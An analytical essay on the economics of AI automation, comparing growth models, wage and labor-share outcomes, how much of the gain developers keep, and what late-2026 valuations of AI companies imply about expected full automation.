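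Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised the model but questioned several of its assumptions. GATE keeps the elasticity between tasks fixed, while Golub expects the way people and AI complement each other to change as AI improves. He also finds the term "accumulable labor" confusing. In his view, algorithms and specialized equipment accumulate, while the digital workers are programs that firms switch on and off. This objection is mostly about wording, because the equipment still has to be built and still limits how many programs can run. His point about the planner matters more. Companies ignore some of AI's potential harms, such as loss of control over weapons, as well as some of its benefits, so it isn't obvious that they invest too little.

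Other critics think GATE underestimates growth. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and it doesn't allow software to improve itself rapidly without a large expansion of computing power and the economy.

### Why similar models give 5 percent or 18 percent

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, uses almost the same production function as the one above but finds much slower growth. It compares two imaginary versions of an advanced economy. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive, mainly by helping researchers. In Agent World, AI agents also do jobs on their own, each doing the work of one to ten people. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain parameters.

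| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few simulations with enormous growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65 percent larger after 20 years. In 2 percent of the simulations, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because computing power is scarce and the agents are inefficient.

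The two parameters that best predict Agent World's advantage are the number of agents a unit of computing power can support and the share of output invested in computing. These correspond to q and s in the growth formula. Sytsma varies the computing share from 0.3 to 10 percent of output, while GATE's planner starts at 24 percent.

People invest even more in Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Their model ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. They simulate four scenarios:

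- In business as usual, machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2 percent a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years, and growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes only five years. Growth reaches the same 18 percent, but sooner.
- In the bout of automation, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains.

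The scenarios also have very different consequences for wages, which the next section covers.

The figure of 18 percent follows from the assumptions. After full automation, a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10 cents' worth of it wears out, leaving a return of 40 percent. By the Ramsey rule, with impatience at 4 percent and a curvature of 2, consumption grows at (40 − 4)/2, or 18 percent a year. To sustain this, people save 56 percent of output. If a dollar of capital produced only 30 cents, growth would be 8 percent, and at 20 cents it would be 3 percent.

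Both models contain the same mechanism, and much of the difference in growth comes from what machine labor costs and how much people are willing to invest in it. Saving more than half of output would be extraordinary, but a return of 40 percent would be extraordinary too.

### Machines that do research

The machines have so far only produced goods, but they could also do research, which would raise A, the state of technology. In an ordinary economy, a one-time doubling of A raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. When labor can be built, the same doubling also raises the growth rate, because B in the formula is proportional to A. With machine workers at $10,000 and a saving rate of 25 percent, doubling A would increase growth from 9 percent to 23 percent a year. Even slow technological progress would therefore make growth accelerate.

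But ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. Machine researchers could offset this because a larger economy can afford more of them.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied both forces in a 2019 paper. In Cunningham's summary, gradually automating the production of goods is compatible with ordinary growth if tasks are strong complements, but gradually automating research could make growth explosive.

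Korinek and Suh derive a condition for this. Suppose that machines do a share p of production tasks and a share r of research tasks, and that h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output goes to infinity in a finite time, which economists call a singularity, if

r > h(1 − p)

If h is 3 and machines do half of both kinds of work, the condition fails, because 0.5 is less than 1.5. If machines do 90 percent of production and half of research, it holds, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. When production is almost fully automated, very little automated research is enough to meet it. The derivation assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, so it leaves out weak links. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a singularity in a model means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

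Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to several fields of research that speed one another up. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if this technological feedback and the extra research that higher output funds are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

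The individual feedback loops are less certain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that AI progress could keep accelerating at about 50 percent through better software alone, about 65 percent through better chip technology alone, and about 80 percent through producing more chips, based on judgment rather than calculation.

The usual models may also exaggerate how much a huge number of researchers can achieve. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because only so many useful research tasks can be done at the same time. The paper still considers a technological explosion likely, but it weakens the usual evidence for one. Jones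 (2025) shows that AI's effect on the pace of research also depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. These differ between fields, so software design could speed up far more than cancer research.

Sytsma's simulations suggest that partly automating research adds little to growth. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 when they make up at least 90 percent. But these latter simulations probably also have the most agents producing goods, so automating research may not explain the whole difference.

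### Land, energy and minerals

Korinek and Suh add to their model an input that machines cannot make more of, such as land or minerals, and find that growth eventually stops. As machines multiply, each has less land and fewer minerals to work with, until another machine is no longer worth building.

How soon this happens depends on the fixed input's share of income. Suppose that a dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year at the moment of full automation, as before, and that owners of land and minerals receive 10 percent of income, the share that Korinek and Suh use. An extra dollar of capital initially earns 45 cents a year. People stop adding capital when this return falls to 14 cents, which just covers wear and people's impatience to consume. By then capital would have grown more than 100,000-fold. If the owners' share were 30 percent, capital would grow only about 21-fold and output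 about eightfold.

These calculations use the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes producers can fairly easily replace scarce minerals with other inputs. If replacing them is harder, minerals' share of income rises as they become scarcer, and growth stops much earlier. A small share of income today is therefore only weak evidence that minerals won't become a constraint.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) examines the physical inputs in more detail. Binder uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast they could expand if robots supplied all the labor. He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. He assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology.

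The economy in Binder's calculation grows this fast because it reinvests nearly all its output, producing machinery, materials, energy and factories but hardly any consumer goods. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

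Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so Binder expects even large increases in its cost to slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. Growth would also start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

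His estimate measures physical goods, not GDP. If factories make a hundred times as many machines, each machine becomes much cheaper, so GDP at current prices rises far less than the number of machines. The estimate is therefore more useful for judging how many houses or weapons an economy could build than for estimating the gain in dollars.

### Slow adoption, regulation and what economists expect

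Few economists forecast anything like these growth rates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting to predict American growth, both overall and if AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It could run research projects by itself, replace any freelance software engineer and control robots in any home or factory.

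| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happened, they expected the American economy to reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. Their typical 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1 to 7 percent a year.

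A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, published under the same title, gives the economists' reasons. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

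Cunningham objects that the experts expect the rapid scenario to add only about 1.5 points to growth, even though it comes close to his own definition of AGI and would be followed by two more decades of progress. Some have told him that their forecasts are moderate because AI could also do great harm. He argues that if so, their low forecasts should be lower in the rapid scenario than overall, but they appear to be higher.

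A newsletter post titled *Groupthink* praises the survey's methods but considers the AI progress in the survey's scenarios too optimistic. That is a reason to doubt the probabilities respondents gave to the scenarios, but not their forecasts of what would happen if progress were rapid.

The forecasts and the growth models differ less than they appear to, because the rapid scenario covers most tasks, while the models reach their highest growth rates when machines can do all of them. With weak links, automating the last few tasks makes a great difference to growth. Binder replies that people freed from all other work could do the tasks that machines can't. He estimates that if one task in twenty still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Production would reach that limit in about 60 years at 5 percent annual growth, but in a little over four years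 if it doubled every year.

Slow adoption is the economists' most common reason, and its effect also depends on how fast potential output grows. Cunningham imagines that the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. If potential output doubles every year, actual output still almost triples in five years and eventually runs only about four years behind. But if potential output grows by 6 percent a year, the same rate of adoption leaves the economy about 16 years behind. People therefore have good reason to dismiss adoption lags if they expect explosive growth and to take them seriously if they expect moderate growth, but neither group can use the lags to show that the other is wrong about growth.

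Cunningham and Binder both argue that to prevent fast growth, regulation would have to hold output ever further below its potential, so the rewards for avoiding the rules would keep rising. Binder adds that if one country banned the robots, another could build them and soon have a much larger industrial base. This is a strong reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but a weaker reason to dismiss ordinary delays, such as slow permits for power plants and factories, because every country could have these at once without agreeing on anything.

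### Two growth paths after 20 years

Growth rates are easier to compare with the $60 trillion wage bill when converted into dollars. Without automation, the running example's output of $110 trillion grows by 2 percent a year and reaches $164 trillion after 20 years. The table applies two faster rates to the world economy: the 5.8 percent average from Sytsma's Agent World and the 18 percent that Korinek and Suh find after full automation.

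| | 5.8% a year | 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output after 20 years | $340 trillion | $3,010 trillion |
| Yearly gain in output | $176 trillion | $2,850 trillion |
| Yearly gain in consumption | $115 trillion | $1,200 trillion |
| Yearly gain in output if growth speeds up only after ten years | $72 trillion | $540 trillion |

The wage bill would have reached $89 trillion by then. The gain in output is about twice that wage bill on the slower path and 32 times on the faster one. A ten-year delay removes about three fifths of the gain at 5.8 percent growth and four fifths at 18 percent. The present value of these gains also depends on how much fast growth raises the discount rate.

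The figures in the consumption row, which measure the social gain, are based on people saving 25 percent of output without automation, 30 percent on the slower path and 56 percent on the faster, 18 percent path. On the faster path, people would consume $48 trillion in the first year instead of $83 trillion. For nearly four years, consumption would stay below what it would have been without automation.

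## How the gain divides between wages, profits and consumers

Output could grow more than 25-fold in 20 years and still leave many workers poorer, because who gains depends on prices. Employers won't pay a person more than they would pay for a machine that does the same work. Companies that compete to sell machine labor can't charge much more than it costs them, so their customers gain. Owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips, factories or land, earn more until supply catches up, which may never happen for land.

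### Wages in the race between automation and investment

When machines can first do a kind of work, there may be too few of them to affect wages. Suppose one chip can do the job of an engineer who earns $50 an hour. While chips are scarce, firms bid the rent on each chip up toward $50 an hour, and the engineer's wage hardly falls.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the rent and the wage fall together as firms add computing power, until machines do all of the newly automated work. By then the people who used to do that work have other jobs, and further computing power raises their wages by making those jobs more productive. The rent keeps falling until chips earn the same return as other equipment. Owning chips is therefore unusually profitable only during the shortage, though Korinek and Suh say the shortage may be long.

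Wages recover in this example because people still have other work to do. In the whole economy, automation crowds people into fewer and fewer tasks, which lowers wages, while investment gives them more capital to work with, which raises wages. With the parameters from Korinek and Suh's simulations, the result depends on what share of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year:

- Up to 9 percent, wages grow twice as fast as automation proceeds. If machines take over 3 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 6 percent.
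- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18 percent, wages collapse to what an equally productive machine earns.

These limits are high because capital in the simulations is very productive, with each dollar producing 50 cents a year. If a dollar produced 30 cents instead, wages would collapse at any rate above 8 percent.

If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people save. The collapse comes before automation is complete, after only about three years if full automation takes five. With these parameters, wages end up 64 percent below their starting level while output keeps growing at 18 percent a year. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages also collapse but start growing again around the ninth year.

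Wages that rise during automation can still fall sharply later. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and different tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over the first 83 percent of tasks, then fall by 85 percent before the automated share reaches 91 percent.

A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the scenario where full automation takes 20 years, the slowdown would have to start in about year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible.

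### Restrepo's model of wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages settle in the long run. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that either people or computing power can do any kind of work:

work done = human labor + computing power / α

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labor. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical work, and that total computing power grows without limit. For physical work, "computing power" also covers energy. Work that benefits from a human touch, such as therapy, has a high but finite α, because enough computing power could make up for the missing person.

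The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Examples include crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

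Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit everything else. People may still do some of this work alongside the machines. Some supplementary work stays entirely human because automating it would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere.

If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. People and machines now add to output separately instead of multiplying each other's productivity. If Q is 9 and H is 1, doubling the computing power raises output from 10A to 19A. If everyone stopped working, output would fall only from 10A to 9A. This is the meaning of the paper's title.

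A worker's wage equals A times the computing power needed to replace that worker. It stays positive because employing a person frees computing power for other uses, but it stops growing because both A and that amount of computing power have become constant. Workers in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn less than this limit, because employers would save money by replacing them if they earned more.

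Current chip prices give only a vague idea of that wage. Restrepo uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 and rented for $3.33 an hour in late 2025, or about $6,700 for a working year of 2,000 hours. If replacing a person took a thousand such chips, it would cost $6.7 million a year, and hardly anyone would be worth replacing until computing became far cheaper.

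The labor share depends much less on this uncertainty. Once machines can do all bottleneck work, it can't exceed H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as computing power grows. Restrepo puts the world's present computing power at 10^21 operations per second. If that doubles every year and the world has 3.5 billion workers, the upper limit on the labor share falls as follows:

| Operations per second to replace a person | Limit reaches 50% | Limit reaches 9% | Limit reaches 1% |
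|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | After 12 years | After 15 years | After 18 years |
| 10^18 | After 22 years | After 25 years | After 28 years |

A thousandfold difference in the computing power needed to replace a person shifts the dates by only ten years. Nobody knows whether computing power can keep doubling for that long, or whether machines will be able to do all bottleneck work by then.

Restrepo also finds that total wages are higher after full automation than before, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. To prove this, Restrepo imagines that some workers set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. They could earn their old wages there, so the rest of the economy must pay workers at least as much on average. The argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start out with plenty of ordinary capital.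 Workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with machines to rent that capital, and could no longer afford as much of it.

The second model is closer to today's economy, in which people work with buildings and equipment. Restrepo points out that even if wages fall, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs still rises. That helps workers who own land or other scarce inputs, but not those who own neither.

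The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. Wages change gradually if developers know how to automate work but lack chips, and jump if chips are plentiful but new methods arrive one at a time. People with the last skills that machines lack can earn large premiums for a while, then lose them suddenly.

In Restrepo's model, automating research raises growth but does not make it explosive, because the model takes the growth of computing power as given. Since most income would go to the owners of computing power, Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

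### If physical work stays human

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes the assumption that computing power can replace people in all essential work. If machines can never do some essential physical work, and output is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on cognitive and physical work, labor keeps half of all income no matter how much computing power there is. Wages then grow with output.

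If replacing physical workers is possible but very expensive, labor keeps its half only temporarily. The paper's example assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. With computing power growing about 22 percent a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23.

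The Cobb-Douglas form is also why labor's share stays at one half. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work were below 1, labor's share would rise toward 100 percent as cognitive work became plentiful, but output would stop growing. If the elasticity were above 1, labor's share would fall toward zero.

More AI can raise wages while lowering labor's share of income, as it does in the baseline of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026). The paper finds that more AI lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above 1, but lowers wages only if the elasticity is above a second, higher threshold. Its baseline estimate of the elasticity lies between the two.

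*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes an economy close to full automation, where total labor income is proportional to the contribution that only people can make, multiplied by the productivity of the economy around them. If that contribution halves while productivity triples, workers as a group earn 50 percent more. Their income can therefore keep rising even when little human work is left.

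### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

Wages could fall much further if some inputs stay scarce. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land, W, to the usual production function:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

If labor and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by a factor of n^c, where c is the share of income that goes to land and minerals. If that share is 10 percent, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage. If it is 30 percent, the same expansion cuts the wage by 87 percent. At 10 percent, land alone therefore has a weak effect on wages, and it would take an expansion of more than a trillionfold to reduce the running example's average wage from $16,500 a year to $1,000.

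People would probably stop adding machines long before that. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed input, they stop once a machine earns only 14 percent of its building cost a year. A person who does the same work earns the same amount, which is $1,400 a year if a machine worker costs $10,000 to build and $420 if it costs $3,000, before adding running costs.

Barnett's central point is that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. When people did all the work, wages couldn't stay that low for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. This limit disappears when machines can do the work and need less than a person does. The principle of comparative advantage implies that people can always gain from trading with more capable machines, but they may not gain enough to buy food.

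Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. Ordinary capital is more likely to be the bottleneck at first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. Better technology could outweigh the shortage for a long time, but not forever. Even 1 percent annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

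Owners of scarce inputs gain what workers lose. If owners of land and minerals keep receiving 10 percent of income, their earnings would rise from $11 trillion a year today to about $300 trillion after 20 years of 18 percent annual growth. Owners of power plants would also earn high returns at first, but others can build more plants. If electricity generation can double as quickly as Binder estimates, those returns might last for years rather than generations.

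Barnett and colleagues argue that people could live well even if wages were very low. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive generous benefits, including minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. If American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, they calculate, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk small in rich democracies. The comparison is less reassuring for people elsewhere, because Qatar's benefits go mainly to citizens, and a poor country that owned few machines would have little to tax.

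### Goods that people want from other people

Customers may continue to pay for human work precisely because a person does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high. In its example, a person's well-being is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, people spend more and more of their income on human services:

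| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that people hardly care about having more of them, and their prices collapse.

Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects spending to shift toward teaching, nursing, hospitality and crafts. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, though people eat more. Imas cites research attributing over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In an experiment by Imas and a co-author, participants valued a human-made art print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more. Imas concedes that labor's share of income could still fall.

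A larger experiment found no general preference for human-made products. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others on its own. The three studies had 1,025 participants. In the first, buyers offered an average of $0.47 to play an AI's game and $0.37 to play a person's. In a later one, the AI's games also beat those of professionals in creative jobs. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, which is not a statistically significant difference.

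A game that people play for a minute is a poor test of the demand for nurses or live music, because the buyer never meets the game's designer. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million fans attended Live Nation's shows in 2025, bringing the company's revenue to more than $25 billion. That revenue is only about 0.02 percent of world output.

Despite its example, Forethought expects human services to slow the fall in the labor share rather than stop it. Other things, such as beaches and patented products, also stay scarce. Human services take up time, and going to a concert means giving up more when machines offer something far better to do. Companies also keep inventing new goods. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, largely because rivals developed so many alternatives.

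The point about new goods seems the strongest, because the numerical example keeps the list of machine-made goods fixed. Laws could still reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh mention judges, priests and lawmakers, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. However, reserving these jobs for people would be hard to defend if machines became much fairer judges.

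### How much of the gain developers keep

Past innovators kept very little of what their innovations were worth. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes a study by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American nonfarm business kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain as profit above the normal return on investment. The rest went mostly to customers through lower prices. Innovators captured about 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and their share then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and rivals copied or improved on their products.

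A lower discount rate would reduce the innovator's 2.2 percent share, because profits come early while the public's gain continues indefinitely. The 2.2 percent is consistent with a discount rate about 9 percentage points above the growth rate. If the gap were 3 points, as in the running example, innovators would keep 0.9 percent, given the same first-year share and rate of decline.

Investors have previously overestimated how much of a productivity gain companies can keep. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of computing, software and telecommunications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that such a rise would make sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of the gain from much faster productivity growth. Under historical estimates of that share, the same gain justified a rise of only $400 billion.

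Developers of machine labor could keep more than past innovators if they were few, kept their methods secret, or owned computing power that rivals couldn't obtain. NBER contrasts patented drugs, whose makers may keep a large fraction of the gain, with weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and the gain goes to users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make AI more like weather forecasting. Price competition and taxes also lower the developers' share. A 30 percent tax on profits would cut that share from 10 percent of the social gain to 7 percent, and would reduce the gain itself only if it discouraged investment.

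A high capture rate requires a lasting advantage. In the running example, a developer captures 15 percent of the gain at first, but this share shrinks by 20 percent a year, so the developer keeps 2 percent of the gain overall. Keeping 10 percent would require an initial share of 50 percent that shrinks by 12 percent a year. Keeping 30 percent would require an initial share of 80 percent that shrinks by 5 percent a year.

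The next table applies these rates to a social gain of $60 trillion a year that grows by 2 percent, with the developers' share held constant. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Share kept by developers | Profit in the first year | Present value at 5% | Present value at 10% | Present value at 10%, after a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 40 | 15 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 | 200 | 75 | 35 |
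| 30% | 18 | 600 | 225 | 105 |

Even the lowest profit is about 18 times Anthropic's yearly revenue in mid-2026. The highest is more than a third of the $50 trillion that all owners of capital, land and firms now receive.

These rates assume that profit is a share of the social gain, as in Nordhaus's study. A monopolist who charged nearly the full human wage could earn more, close to $54 trillion a year, but the money would come from workers' lost pay.

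A low capture rate wouldn't guarantee that everyone shares in the gain, because people need an income to buy goods even when competition makes them cheap. In Restrepo's model, sellers compete perfectly and developers earn no extra profit, yet nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

### When falling prices hide the gain

Output statistics can miss much of what buyers gain. In the first section's example, machines multiplied desk work by ten while physical work stayed the same, and output rose to 1.8 times its old level at an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity, the price of desk work falls by 99 percent relative to physical work. If people spent $50 on each before, and the price of physical work doesn't change, they now spend $5 on desk work and $50 on physical work. The same change looks very different depending on how statisticians measure it:

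| Measure of output | Change |
|---|---|
| Total spending | −45% |
| Quantities valued at the new prices | +9% |
| Quantities valued at continually updated prices | +82% |
| Quantities valued at the old prices | +450% |

The third measure matches the true rise in output. Most rich countries approximate it by updating prices once a year, so their real growth figures would be roughly right if prices fell gradually. But total spending, which determines what sellers earn and what governments can tax, would fall by almost half.

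Even the best price adjustment misses work that leaves the market. If someone replaces an accountant who charges $300 with a free AI tool, measured output falls by $300, though the tax return still gets done. Statisticians also value many public services at what they cost to provide, so if machines taught children equally well for a tenth of the cost, measured education output could fall sharply.

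High prices can mislead in the opposite direction. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a scarce or monopolized input can have a high price while making people worse off. If the only supplier of an essential mineral doubled its price and customers had to keep buying the same amount, they would spend twice as much and get no more of it.

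## What investment and market prices say about the expected gain

When investors buy shares in an AI developer, they put a price on part of the gain from full automation. Working backward from that price gives a rough idea of what they expect. This requires assumptions about how large the gain would be, how much of it developers will keep and when it will arrive, but not a forecast of how developers will automate each task.

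### From a share price to a chance of success

If full automation were the only thing a developer could ever profit from, its market value would be

market value = p × k × V × D

Dividing the market value by k × V × D gives p, the chance that full automation happens. Here k is the share of the social gain that the developer keeps, V is the present value of the gain if it began today, and D is the factor that discounts V for delay. In the running example, V is $2,000 trillion, and a ten-year wait makes D about 0.75.

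Even Anthropic's market value needs checking, because news reports of it differ. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued it at $1.5 trillion according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). A week earlier, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) had given a maximum of $1.02 trillion, while Dina's *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) gave $1.4 trillion for the same offering. At the top proposed price of $78 a share, the $1.02 trillion figure implies about 13 billion shares and the $1.4 trillion figure about 18 billion.

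The two share counts still gave different valuations on December 3, when the shares closed at $121.04. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company at $1.57 trillion that day, which matches the smaller count, while the larger count gives about $2.2 trillion. The larger count seems right for this purpose, because the valuation should include everyone with a claim on future profits.

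OpenAI is still private, and investors most recently valued it at a reported $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). SpaceX passed $2 trillion after its June listing, according to Lee (2026), in *SpaceX's US$2T debut forces Wall Street to tear up mega-cap map*. Its shares fell 12 percent in the 30 days to November 27, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). Much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellite internet, so the table counts only $0.5 trillion of it as AI, which is a guess.

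| Company | Latest valuation | Amount counted here |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion (December 3) | $2.2 trillion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (early November) | $1.25 trillion |
| SpaceX | Above $2 trillion (June) | $0.5 trillion |
| Total | | About $4 trillion |

Google and Meta are missing because their share prices mostly reflect advertising and other businesses.

If these developers kept 2 percent of the $2,000 trillion, about the share Nordhaus found for past innovators, they would receive $40 trillion. A market value of $4 trillion then implies a 10 percent chance that they will receive it.

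But share prices show only the product of p and k. A value of $4 trillion could reflect a 2 percent chance of keeping 10 percent of the gain or a 20 percent chance of keeping 1 percent. The implied chance also depends on the discount rate and the time until full automation. The next table gives the chance of full automation implied by a value of $4 trillion.

| Share kept by developers | 5% rate, now | 5% rate, 10-year wait | 10% rate, now | 10% rate, 10-year wait |
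|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 27% | 53% | Over 100% |
| 2% | 10% | 13% | 27% | 57% |
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4% |

A chance above 100 percent means those assumptions cannot explain the price. The range is so wide that someone who thinks full automation is likely and someone who thinks it is very unlikely could both consider today's prices fair.

The implied chance would double to 20 percent if rival developers and chip makers took half of the 2 percent share, which is for all innovators together. Faster growth would also raise the implied chance by increasing the discount rate. At 10 percent growth and a curvature of 2, the gain is worth only about $550 trillion, and the implied chance rises to 36 percent.

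The implied chance of full automation is lower if ordinary sales account for part of the companies' value. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI each have $200 billion of revenue in 2030, about three times Anthropic's yearly rate in mid-2026. If they keep 30 percent of it as profit and investors pay 25 times yearly profit, each would be worth $1.5 trillion in 2030, or about $2 trillion today for the two together at a 10 percent discount rate. That is half of the $4 trillion, so the implied chance falls to 5 percent. With a profit margin of 40 percent and a multiple of 35, ordinary sales would account for nearly the whole $4 trillion, and investors could be paying today's prices while giving full automation almost no chance.

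### How much a share price can swing in two weeks

Anthropic lost almost $500 billion of market value in its first four trading days. Duprey blames the company's two classes of shares, its lack of profit and rising Treasury yields (*Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, 2026). The shares reached a low of $73.85 on November 25, then recovered all their losses within six trading days, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026).

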